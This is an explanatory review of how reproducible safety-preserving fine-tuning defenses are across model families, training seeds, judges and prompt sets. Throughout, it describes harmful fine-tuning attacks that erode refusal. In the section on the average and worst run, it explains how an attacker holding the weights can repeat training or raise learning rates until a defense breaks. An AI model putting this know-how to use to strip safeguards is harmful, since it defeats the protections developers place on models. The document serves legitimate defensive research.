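# Reproducibility of safety-preserving fine-tuning results across model families and training seeds

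## How safety-preserving fine-tuning is tested

Safety-preserving fine-tuning is the practice of training a language model further on new data without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Before release, developers train chat models to refuse such requests, for example to write a phishing email. Users then fine-tune these models for their own work by training them on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). This often makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of methods meant to prevent this, usually with results showing that the method works. Those results may not recur when somebody else runs the experiment, when the random numbers used in training change, or when the method is applied to another model. Judging whether they will requires some knowledge of how the experiments are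 run.

### Safety erosion

Safety erosion is an increase in a model's compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning, whether or not the training data is harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful prompts and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share of answers with the most harmful score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama.

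The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers that was not designed to make models unsafe. After one pass through the data, the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

Fine-tuning also erodes safety in later models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts it complies with, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They argue that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, and that the damage is in the last layers, where recognition leads to refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one closed 96.9% of the gap between their preferences for refusing. If refusal does depend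 on such a small and sensitive part of the network, chance differences between training runs could plausibly change whether the model refuses.

Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), because training all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. With a rank of 16, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA delays the erosion of safety more than it prevents it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama was at 2.4% after 100 examples with LoRA and at 44.8% after 5,000.

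### Where defenses act

A defense is any change to training or weights meant to prevent or repair safety erosion. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts most defenses by when they act.

- Alignment-stage defenses come before anyone else fine-tunes the model. RepNoise, the method of *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes the model's internal activations on harmful material towards random noise, so that later harmful training has little to build on.
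- Fine-tuning-stage defenses constrain or supplement the downstream training itself. SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module to LoRA, which keeps the new updates from moving the model far along the directions that carry its safety behavior.
- Post-tuning defenses edit the weights afterwards. SafeLoRA (a different method, despite the name) takes the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its version without safety training, treats that difference as the safe direction, and projects straying updates onto it.

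Who can rely on a defense depends on whether it is applied before, during or after fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls all three stages, but a developer who publishes the weights controls only the first, because people who download them don't have to train with SaLoRA or apply SafeLoRA afterward.

### The standard test

Nearly every defense paper runs a version of the same experiment. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) gives a recent and fairly complete example. Its defense is replay, which mixes safety examples into the task data during fine-tuning.

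1. Take a chat model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Google's Gemma-2-9B as a further check.
2. Apply the defense. To each task's 5,000 examples they added 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. (An alignment-stage defense would be a training run of its own at this point, and a post-tuning defense would wait until after step 3.)
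3. Fine-tune. They trained with LoRA on three tasks in a row: code, summaries in German, and science questions.
4. Put harmful prompts to the result. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, leaving out its copyright items.
5. Have a judge label the answers. The judge is the classifier or language model that decides whether a response is harmful; theirs was a classifier trained for HarmBench.
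6. Compare with an undefended model that has gone through the same fine-tuning.

Step 5 produces a harm score, which is any measure of how often or how fully a model complies with harmful prompts. The most common measure is attack success rate. Some researchers average a 1-to-5 rating, and some only search the answers for refusal phrases. The StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether the model refuses with how specific and convincing its answer is.

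The safety-preservation gain is then a difference of two harm scores:

gain = (harm score after fine-tuning without the defense) − (harm score after the same fine-tuning with it)

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the safety examples in two ways: to train the model on the supplied answers, and to hold its outputs on those examples close to the original model's. The attack success rates they report for the version that does both, averaged over six orders of the three tasks, give these gains:

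| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, undefended | Fine-tuned, defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 7.4% | 61.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 1.1% | 32.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 2.1% | 6.4 points |

The defended Gemma complied with fewer harmful prompts than the defended Mistral, although the last column makes the defense look barely effective on Gemma. Fine-tuning eroded Gemma's safety so little that even a perfect defense could have gained only 8.5 points. For Mistral, the last column overstates how much safety the defense preserved. Fine-tuning reduced that model's safety by 16.6 points, but the column credits the defense with preserving 61.3 because the replayed refusals also removed harmful compliance that was present before fine-tuning.

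The word "same" in the definition also needs care, because the ordinary undefended runs in this study took 936 training updates per task, while the defended runs took 1,032 and grouped their examples differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore trained a second undefended baseline on the defended runs' schedule. Average attack success changed by at most 3.3 points, which is rather serious for a gain of 6 points but negligible for a gain of 61.

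A model can also get a good harm score by refusing everything, so a proper test reports performance on ordinary tasks too. For example, the version of replay that trained only on the supplied answers cut Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0%, but the resulting model refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 13.0%. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early proposal for testing defenses, also requires the attack data to differ from the data used to build the defense, since a real defender will not have the attacker's examples.

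### What can change the result

Each step of the test involves a choice or a chance event that can change the gain. The choice of model is the most visible of these, as the table shows, while the defense's own training run is the easiest to overlook. Training an alignment-stage defense involves random choices, but a re-test usually starts from the one checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that the inventors released. Repeated attacks on that checkpoint can't show whether training the defense again would produce an equally good result.

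In fine-tuning, the seed fixes random choices such as the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that undefended Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% when they changed only the order of the three tasks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the measured strength of two defenses changed when they switched training programs but kept the same settings.

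Chat models normally draw each next word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a word other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 they always pick the most likely. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, five times each at four temperatures. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts received different labels across the five repeats. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to noise in the judge and, probably, to rounding on graphics processors. The overall harm score varies less than these percentages suggest, because a prompt that flips to compliance can offset one that flips to refusal.

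The choice of prompts can matter more than the factors above. On HarmBench, the defended Llama models gained 32.4 points. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the same undefended models complied with only 12.8% of prompts and the defended ones with none, so the gain was 12.8 points. Any such set is also a small sample of the harmful requests people might make, which adds sampling error.

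Finally there is the judge. For *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labeled the same 190 answers, and GPT-4o found compliance in 12.1% of them against GPT-5.2's 4.7%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation among several judges. A judge that is equally lenient towards both models may still rank them correctly. The worse problem is a judge whose errors depend on whose answers it reads, and the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges with 6,642 human labels, found just this: accuracy shifted with the model, the attack and the topic. A defense that changes how a model writes could therefore change its harm score without changing how much help it gives. (The audit's alarming title needs a discount. It dealt mainly with adversarial prompts, and people labeled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so the many answers which that judge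 had passed as safe are missing from it.)

### Repeatability, reproducibility and transfer

"Does the result hold up?" is three questions, and a defense can pass one and fail the next.

A safety result is repeatable if the same checkpoint gets the same score when tested again, and reproducible if a fresh run of the same recipe with a new seed also gets that score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the two separately by testing single checkpoints five times and repeating each fine-tuning run with five seeds. When they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, the spread across seeds included randomness from both training and sampling. At temperature 0, they could attribute nearly all of the spread to training.

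Good repeatability is easy to achieve. A program that fixes the data order and decodes at temperature 0 will return nearly the same number every time, but these repeated runs don't measure how the result would change with another data order. Reproducibility in the fuller sense, where a different group writes its own code from the published description, is harder to achieve.

A gain found on one model transfers if it recurs on another size or another model family (models from one developer that share an architecture line and training approach, such as Llama or Qwen). The direction of a gain can transfer even when its size does not. Replay lowered harmful compliance on all three models in the table, but the size of the reduction differed almost tenfold. Sometimes the protection does not transfer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six alignment-stage defenses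 on four models under prolonged harmful fine-tuning. One of them, VAA, kept harm low throughout on Zephyr-7B but not on the other three models.

### The average run and the worst run

How to interpret results that vary across runs depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues, in their work on open-weight models, distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. A clinic that adapts a model to its own notes trains once or twice, with whatever seed the software supplies, and isn't seeking an unsafe result. The average over runs is a sensible forecast of what it will get, but the spread matters too because the clinic will deploy only one model.

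An attacker who holds the weights can repeat the training and keep the most harmful result. Suppose an undefended model has a harmfulness score of 75% in every run, and a defended one scores 5% in four runs and 75% in the fifth. The defense lowers the average score by 56 points, which benefits a clinic fine-tuning the model for its own use. But an attacker can discard the first four runs, which are short, and keep the fifth. If a single run breaks the defense with probability p, at least one of k independent runs breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.2, that probability is 67% after five runs and 89% after ten.

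The attacker also acts after the defender has released the weights, and can choose the data, the learning rate and how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues varied the learning rate and the length of training. In all 72 of their defended runs, the model ended more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. Some defenses can still have value, because in several runs harm rose only as general capability fell, and an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful. But on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models' harm scores finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

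A worst-case claim can be limited in scope as long as it states its limits. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a defense would specify the datasets, learning rates, training lengths and number of attempts it covers, and report the most harmful model that anyone produced within those limits.

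## Models, prompts and seeds reported in defense papers

Researchers measure a safety-preservation gain on particular models, with particular prompts and a certain number of training runs. How far anyone can rely on that gain elsewhere depends on how many of each they used. Five defense papers from 2024 to November 2026 illustrate how much of this researchers report. The papers cover all three stages at which a defense can act, but they are not a survey of the field. Lisa, Vaccine, Booster, TAR and SaLoRA, other well-known defenses, appear only where researchers ran them as baselines (the rival methods a paper compares with its own).

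Two of the methods are RepNoise, from *Representation Noising*, and SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safe LoRA*. The other three are newer:

- AsFT, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, works during fine-tuning. It uses the same safe direction as SafeLoRA, and adds to the training loss a penalty of λ times the squared size of whatever part of the update points away from that direction.
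- GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, records the internal activations that harmful prompts produce. It then lets LoRA change the weights only in directions that those activations don't use.
- BECON, from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, is an alignment-stage defense. It reshapes the loss around the released weights so that training on harmful data makes slow progress.

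In the table, "not stated" means the paper gives no figure, and "not checked" means an appendix might give one. BeaverTails is a public collection of questions and answers that people labeled for harm.

| Defense | Models in main experiments | Other models | Harmful test prompts | Judge | Seeds | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, *Representation Noising* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat and Qwen 0.5B–7B, in an appendix | BeaverTails questions; number not checked | BeaverTails classifier | Not checked | None beside the main scores |
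| SafeLoRA, Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Not checked | The 11-category set of Qi, Zeng and colleagues; number not checked | GPT-4 ratings; refusal phrases | Not checked | Not checked |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, mainly on one task | Unseen malicious instructions; number not stated | BeaverTails classifier, with Llama Guard 3 as a check | Not stated | None |
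| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on one task | Unseen malicious prompts; number not stated | BeaverTails classifier | Not stated | None |
| BECON, Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in appendices | 699 from BeaverTails-Evaluation | BeaverTails classifier | Three; one for most open-weight tests | In some appendix tables only |

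### How far the results rest on Llama-2

Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in July 2023, is the only model in the main experiments of all five papers. The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters and appears only in an appendix.

Even "Llama-2-7B" doesn't always refer to the same starting model. Four of the papers start from Meta's chat version. Nguyen and colleagues instead run their own alignment stage, training the model on refusals before they attack it. In their survey, Huang and colleagues, who invented Lisa, Vaccine and Booster, also start from a Llama-2-7B without safety training because they want to control the alignment stage. This design tests safety learned in a short training run, which may be easier or harder to preserve than the safety training in Meta's chat version.

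Without a defense, Yang and colleagues got a harm score of 56.0% after fine-tuning Llama-2 on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were grade-school math problems from GSM8K and 10% were harmful. Nguyen and colleagues got 15.6% with the same number of examples, math dataset and harmful share. The two setups differed in starting point, harmful data, learning rate and LoRA rank. A defense can reduce the harm score by no more than the undefended score, so comparing reductions across the two papers is a poor way to compare the defenses.

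The papers also differ in how thoroughly they test other models. Hsu and colleagues included Llama-3 in their main experiments, though it comes from the same developer as Llama-2. Yang and colleagues tested four models, mainly on AGNEWS, a news classification task, and say that the results are consistent on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested three models, but only on GSM8K. Nguyen and colleagues ran the only full cross-family experiment of the five, testing three families on three tasks.

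They tested newer models less extensively. For Qwen3-4B, they report results for undefended fine-tuning, Booster and BECON. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they report only Booster and BECON, so readers can't calculate how much more safety either defense preserves than undefended fine-tuning on those two models.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues is narrow but useful, because it puts several defenses on the same four models. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training data, BEA ties refusals to a secret trigger in the prompt, and Lisa alternates between safety data and the user's data. (The Lisa row is for the variant that starts from a chat model.) Subtracting each defended harm score from the undefended one gives these gains, in percentage points:

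| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended harm score | 17.6% | 73.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| Gain from SafeInstr | 0.8 | 54.8 | 42.0 | 24.4 |
| Gain from BEA | 1.2 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
| Gain from Lisa | 0.8 | 54.0 | 21.6 | 17.3 |
| Gain from SafeLoRA | 12.0 | 47.2 | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Gain from AsFT | 13.6 | 58.4 | 44.0 | 26.0 |

AsFT has the largest gain on all four models, but the size of its lead varies. It beats SafeInstr by 12.8 points on Llama-2, where the researchers ran nearly all their other tests, and by 3.6, 2.0 and 1.6 points on the other three models. Someone who looked only at the Llama-2 results could reject SafeInstr without learning that it nearly matches AsFT on the other models.

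SafeInstr failed on Llama-2 with the news articles but gained 38.4 points on the same model with GSM8K. The failure is specific to one combination of model and task, which is a reason to vary both.

GuardSpace's advantage over SafeInstr also shrinks when the model changes. On GSM8K with Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues report a harm score of 3.6% for GuardSpace and 17.6% for SafeInstr. On Gemma the two tie at 2.8%, and the GuardSpace model solves fewer of the math problems (70.2% against 76.2%). The researchers say their method reached the lowest harm score on all three models, although on Gemma it shares that score with SafeInstr. Their conclusion also lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the models tested, but the results are for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct instead.

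Reliance on one model can also mislead researchers about why a defense works. BECON has two main parts. One flattens the harmful loss, so that each training step has little slope to follow. The other raises the loss's condition number, which is the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

Gradient descent tends to be slow when κ is large, because a step small enough for the sharp directions makes little progress along the gentle ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed, since a high κ only raises an upper limit on how slow training can be. They give this as their reason for adding the flattening part.

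In the main text, they test the parts separately on the default setting, Llama-2 and GSM8K. Raising κ alone lowers the harm score there by 3.8 points, compared with 20.2 for the full method, so it appears to contribute little. An appendix repeats the κ-only test for four models and three tasks. In each of the other eleven combinations, raising κ alone achieves at least 72% of the full method's reduction. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it does better than the full method, with a harm score of 3.1% compared with 4.8%.

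Newer papers are better in some ways, but the improvement isn't steady. The 2026 experiments use several model families, repeated seeds and a stated number of prompts, while the two 2025 papers have only the several families. RepNoise, from 2024, covered a wider range of model sizes than any later paper in the table. The main experiments in November 2026 still used models from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose these models to allow direct comparison with earlier work, such as Vaccine, Lisa and Booster.

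### What missing prompt counts and seeds leave open

Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues don't state how many harmful prompts they used, but nearly all the harm scores in both papers are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be with 250 prompts. If they used 250, GuardSpace had 9 harmful answers on Llama-2 and GSM8K, compared with 36 for AsFT, and SafeInstr's gain of 0.8 points on Llama-2 was a difference of two answers.

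Neither paper states the number of seeds, and each setting has a single score with no spread. One table from Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the spread might matter. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K with a growing share of harmful examples, and the undefended harm scores were:

| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
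| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The undefended run's score falls by 22 points between 10% and 15% harmful data. This is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why more harmful data should make a model safer. GuardSpace's own scores hardly move, which is a strength, but the change in the undefended run reduces its gain from 52.4 points at 10%, the paper's default setting, to 31.2 points at 15%. Chance variation in the baseline affects the gain just as much as chance variation in the defended model, though readers usually worry about the defended model.

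Errors are also harder to catch when a paper reports only a single number for each result. For the variant of Lisa that starts from a base model, Yang and colleagues report a harm score of 27.2% in four tables and 17.2% in a fifth, though the setting should be the same. The lower figure is probably a typing error, but that table's average includes it.

In the BECON experiments, Nguyen and colleagues averaged results over three seeds for their tests of fine-tuning services, but their main tables leave out the spread. On Qwen-2 with GSM8K, for example, Booster scores 2.19% and BECON 2.48%, a difference of two answers in 699. In an appendix, they report a standard deviation of 1.47 points across seeds for the κ-only version of BECON on the same model and task. If the full method varies by a similar amount, the order of the two defenses in this comparison is uncertain.

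For attacks on openly released weights, they used one seed to save compute. They later reran two settings in which RepNoise had beaten BECON, and the order reversed in both with two further seeds. This check is more careful than most papers offer, but it is lopsided because they didn't rerun any setting in which BECON had won.

The papers vary less in how they judge safety than in which models they test. Four of the five rely on classifiers trained on BeaverTails, which makes their scores easier to compare but exposes them to the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues defend the choice by citing 80% to 100% agreement with human labels, depending on which language model produced the answers. At 80%, the classifier's labels differ from the human ones on one answer in five. That is a weak basis for comparing defenses that differ by one or two points, and a weaker one for comparing gains between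 model families.

### Safety regions and re-tuning for each model

Some defenses locate the part of the network that carries safety behavior and then protect it. If that part differs between models, settings that work for one model may protect too little or too much of another.

SafeLoRA, by Hsu and colleagues, corrects only the layers whose updates deviate most from the safe direction, and the user decides how many. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed corrections in about 11% of layers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35% for a good balance between safety and usefulness. Both models have 32 blocks, and the researchers applied LoRA to two matrices in each, so these percentages correspond to roughly 7 and up to 22 of 64 matrices.

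The SafeLoRA paper calls its method "model-agnostic", and the procedure does apply to any model with a published base version, but the setting has to be found again for each model. Llama-3 needed correcting in more places than Llama-2, which the paper attributes to the strength of each model's original alignment. That may be right, but the two models were also trained differently. On purely harmful data, Llama-3's learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) was 0.001, twenty times Llama-2's. Larger updates could also need correcting in more places, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

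These figures give only the size of the region. Its position matters more for defenses that freeze a particular run of "safety layers". A list of layer numbers chosen for one family can't be applied directly to another, because Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, Qwen-2-7B has 28 and Gemma-2-9B has 42.

Yang and colleagues measured something related: how far a model's weights can move in a given direction before its safety fails. Movement along the safe direction was much less dangerous than movement in a harmful direction in all three models they measured, so the general pattern transfers. The distances vary a good deal:

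| Tolerated movement | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the safe direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

AsFT reduced Gemma's harm score to 6.0% with λ kept at 1, and the paper describes no tuning for individual models. Gemma might have needed a heavier penalty, because it tolerates less than half as much harmful movement as Llama-2 and about a third as much as Qwen. The paper reports that any λ from 0.1 to 10 works, which would explain why these differences mattered little, but it describes checking that range on several datasets, not on several models.

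GuardSpace finds the safety-related directions in each model from that model's own responses to 520 harmful prompts, so their location needs no manual tuning, but it fixes the size of the trainable part at 128 components per layer. Zhang and colleagues tested the number of components and the number of prompts on only one model and task, Llama-2 with GSM8K. Harm stayed low with 128 to 512 components and jumped at 1,024. The harm score was 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts, which were too few to build the protection, and between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

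Nguyen and colleagues used one configuration of BECON for all their service experiments, except that they reduced the batch size for Gemma because of memory limits. They suspect that this lowered performance somewhat on GSM8K. Even so, fixed settings test transfer more fairly than a new search for each model, since a search that uses the harm score can find settings that suit the test prompts.

Fixed settings are less fair to the baselines. In the same experiments, models defended with Vaccine ended with a higher harm score than undefended models in six of nine cases, including all three on Gemma. Vaccine may not transfer to Gemma, or it may need different settings there. The researchers don't report tuning it for each model, so we can't tell which from this result.

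### Why a reused setup makes a method look general

Researchers have good reasons to repeat an earlier setup. It makes comparison easier, reviewers expect it, and running every competing defense on new models takes a lot of compute. But several papers can then report matching results without having tested anything new.

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a defense on Llama-2, and chance shifts each measured gain with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring version will look about 9 points better than it is. Testing it on a new model with new prompts would remove this inflation. If a later team reuses the same model and prompts, its result will still include any inflation due to that model and those prompts, and a team that copies the published score will copy all of the inflation along with it.

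The Llama-2 baseline results in the GuardSpace paper seem to be copied from Yang and colleagues. The comparison has seven baseline rows, each with a harm score and a task accuracy on three tasks, and all 42 numbers are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published. Zhang and colleagues say that they follow the AsFT setup but don't say that they copied its results. Separate training runs would almost never agree on 42 figures, so the table very probably compares new GuardSpace runs with old baseline runs. Any difference in software or hardware between the old and new runs could then raise or lower GuardSpace's scores relative to the baselines. Qi and colleagues found, in work on open-weight models, that changing only the training program can alter a defense's measured strength. The matching AsFT scores in the two papers would also come from a single measurement.

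When later researchers run a baseline themselves, their settings may differ from those its inventors chose. Zhang and colleagues list SafeLoRA with corrections in 40 layers, citing earlier settings. If they count layers as its inventors did, that is 63% of Llama-2's adapted matrices, compared with the 11% that Hsu and colleagues found sufficient. The larger number may suit the different training data. In that case, SafeLoRA needed re-tuning even on the model for which its inventors had tuned it. The GuardSpace team left SaLoRA out of the comparison because their reproduction of it scored below every other baseline.

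Papers that share a setup also share its choice of attack. Huang and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.00001, partly because it limits the rise in harm score while still letting the model learn its task. That is sensible for a company that controls the fine-tuning of its customers' models. Nguyen and colleagues use the same rate in their service experiments, where BECON does well on all three families. When they attacked Llama-2 with purely harmful data, BECON's harm score was 1.0% at that rate and 34.3% at a rate five times higher. The results on three families at the lower rate are evidence that BECON's protection transfers between families, but they give no reason to expect it to hold on any of them under harsher training.

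Faults in a dataset can also spread from one paper to another. RepNoise introduced a filtered subset of BeaverTails that other papers, including Booster, reused. Qi and colleagues found overlap among the examples used to build the defense, attack the model and test it, and Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the problem. A defense can therefore train on some of the attacker's examples, so gains measured on this data may be too high on every model, however many families a paper includes.

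Nguyen and colleagues built separate sets of 4,972 examples for the defense, 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. They also attacked only Llama-2 with harmful examples from a different collection, PureBad. BECON kept the harm score below 3% on all three tasks, while undefended models scored between 11.3% and 15.8%.

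## Differences between training seeds

Few of the papers above report how much harm scores vary when only the seed changes. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, wanted to study remedies for safety erosion, but decided to first find out whether the safety of two fine-tuned models could be meaningfully compared. Their 2025 experiments measure how much the results of fine-tuning without a defense vary from run to run, which matters because every safety-preservation gain is the difference between a defended score and an undefended one.

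### Re-testing a model and retraining it

The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Dolly is a collection of questions with human-written answers. Both versions left out safety-related questions, and the researchers cut Alpaca to match Dolly's 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, reshuffling the data each time. Each run used LoRA and lasted five epochs (full passes through the data), with a checkpoint saved after each epoch, for a total of 100 checkpoints. They saved another 50 in a side experiment that trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

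Each checkpoint answered the 440 harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with ten prompts for each of 44 kinds of harm. A judge model trained for the benchmark labeled the answers, and the harm score was the share of requests that the checkpoint fulfilled. The researchers sampled answers at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

They found that five tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7 gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A single test may therefore give an unusually high or low score. Larsen's repeated tests measured only repeatability, because they involved no retraining. Even at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same answer in all five repeats for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B for 17.6%.

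The paper reports that runs differing only in their seed also produced models with different harm scores. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The paper gives these figures directly after discussing temperature 0.7, so they almost certainly refer to that setting, and the gap of 0.09 is partly due to chance in sampling the answers.

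Fine-tuning raised the harm score substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, though the size of the increase was much less consistent. Smaller effects were harder to establish. For example, Llama's average score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

Two features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the checkpoints that Meta and Mistral AI released without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those, some of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all rather than losing a habit of refusal. The judge may also have scored poor answers unreliably. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins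 and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, reports that fine-tuned models can respond incoherently to safety prompts and that automated judges are unreliable on such responses.

### Estimating a standard deviation from a range

Fraser and colleagues plot the lowest and highest scores over five runs. To compare their results with other studies, it helps to convert this range into a standard deviation, which describes how far a typical run falls from the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected range depends on the number of runs as follows:

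| Number of runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected range, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.08 |

For five runs, then:

standard deviation ≈ range / 2.33 = 9 points / 2.33 ≈ 3.9 points

The range grows with the number of runs even when the underlying variation stays the same, so a range over three seeds isn't directly comparable with a range over five.

The estimate of 3.9 points is rough, because five runs with a range of 9 points are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 11 points. It is also biased upward, because the researchers singled out this case as the most extreme of 20 conditions at temperature 0.7 (two models, two datasets and five epochs). If the true standard deviation were the same in all 20, the largest of 20 independent ranges would be about 4.1 standard deviations, so a largest range of 9 points would imply a standard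 deviation of only 2.2 points. The epochs aren't independent, since each run passes through all five. Treating the data as only four independent conditions gives 2.8 points. A typical standard deviation between 2 and 3 points therefore fits the extreme case better than 3.9 does.

Sampling answers can explain only part of the gap. With 440 independently sampled answers and a score near 0.78, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22 / 440), or 2.0 percentage points. That would spread five scores over about 4.6 points on average, so differences in training probably account for much of the rest.

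The same spread carries over to safety-preservation gains. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points and comes from one run, the gain has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. With five seeds on each side it falls to 1.9. Even if a defense keeps harm near zero in every run, the uncertainty of a single-run gain can't fall below the baseline's 3 points. (The choice of harmful prompts adds a further error.)

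### Where erosion recurs and how much it varies

Guo and colleagues tested whether erosion recurs in chat models that do refuse harmful requests. They used the released versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and made two more versions of each with extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained all the weights of these six models on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, using two fine-tuning seeds. Attack success rose by between 56 and 86 points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The extra safety training had reduced attack success to zero before this fine-tuning but didn't prevent the rise.

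Smaller differences between models are less certain. After training on Alpaca, the released Llama complied with more harmful prompts than the released Qwen (75.4% against 63.6%), but after training on Dolly, the order reversed (66.9% against 73.6%). The paper reports only the average of the two seeds, with no spread, so readers can't tell whether the reversal is due to the training data or chance. A separate experiment gives some indication of how much results vary between runs. The three Llama models were again fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca examples, apparently with the same settings, and the results differed from the main ones by 0.8, 2.7 and 3.8 points.

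The results also show that recurrence depends on the training method. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success on the released Qwen fell from 7.3% to 4.5%. After 5,000 examples, it was 9.1%, only about two points above the starting level.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on seeds and lists the score of every run, although its main subject is whether fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests internally. The main experiments cover eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, five harmless datasets and three fine-tuning seeds, all with LoRA and 1,600 training examples. Additional experiments train all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets. Each of the resulting 138 fine-tuned models answered 288 harmful prompts at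 temperature 0.

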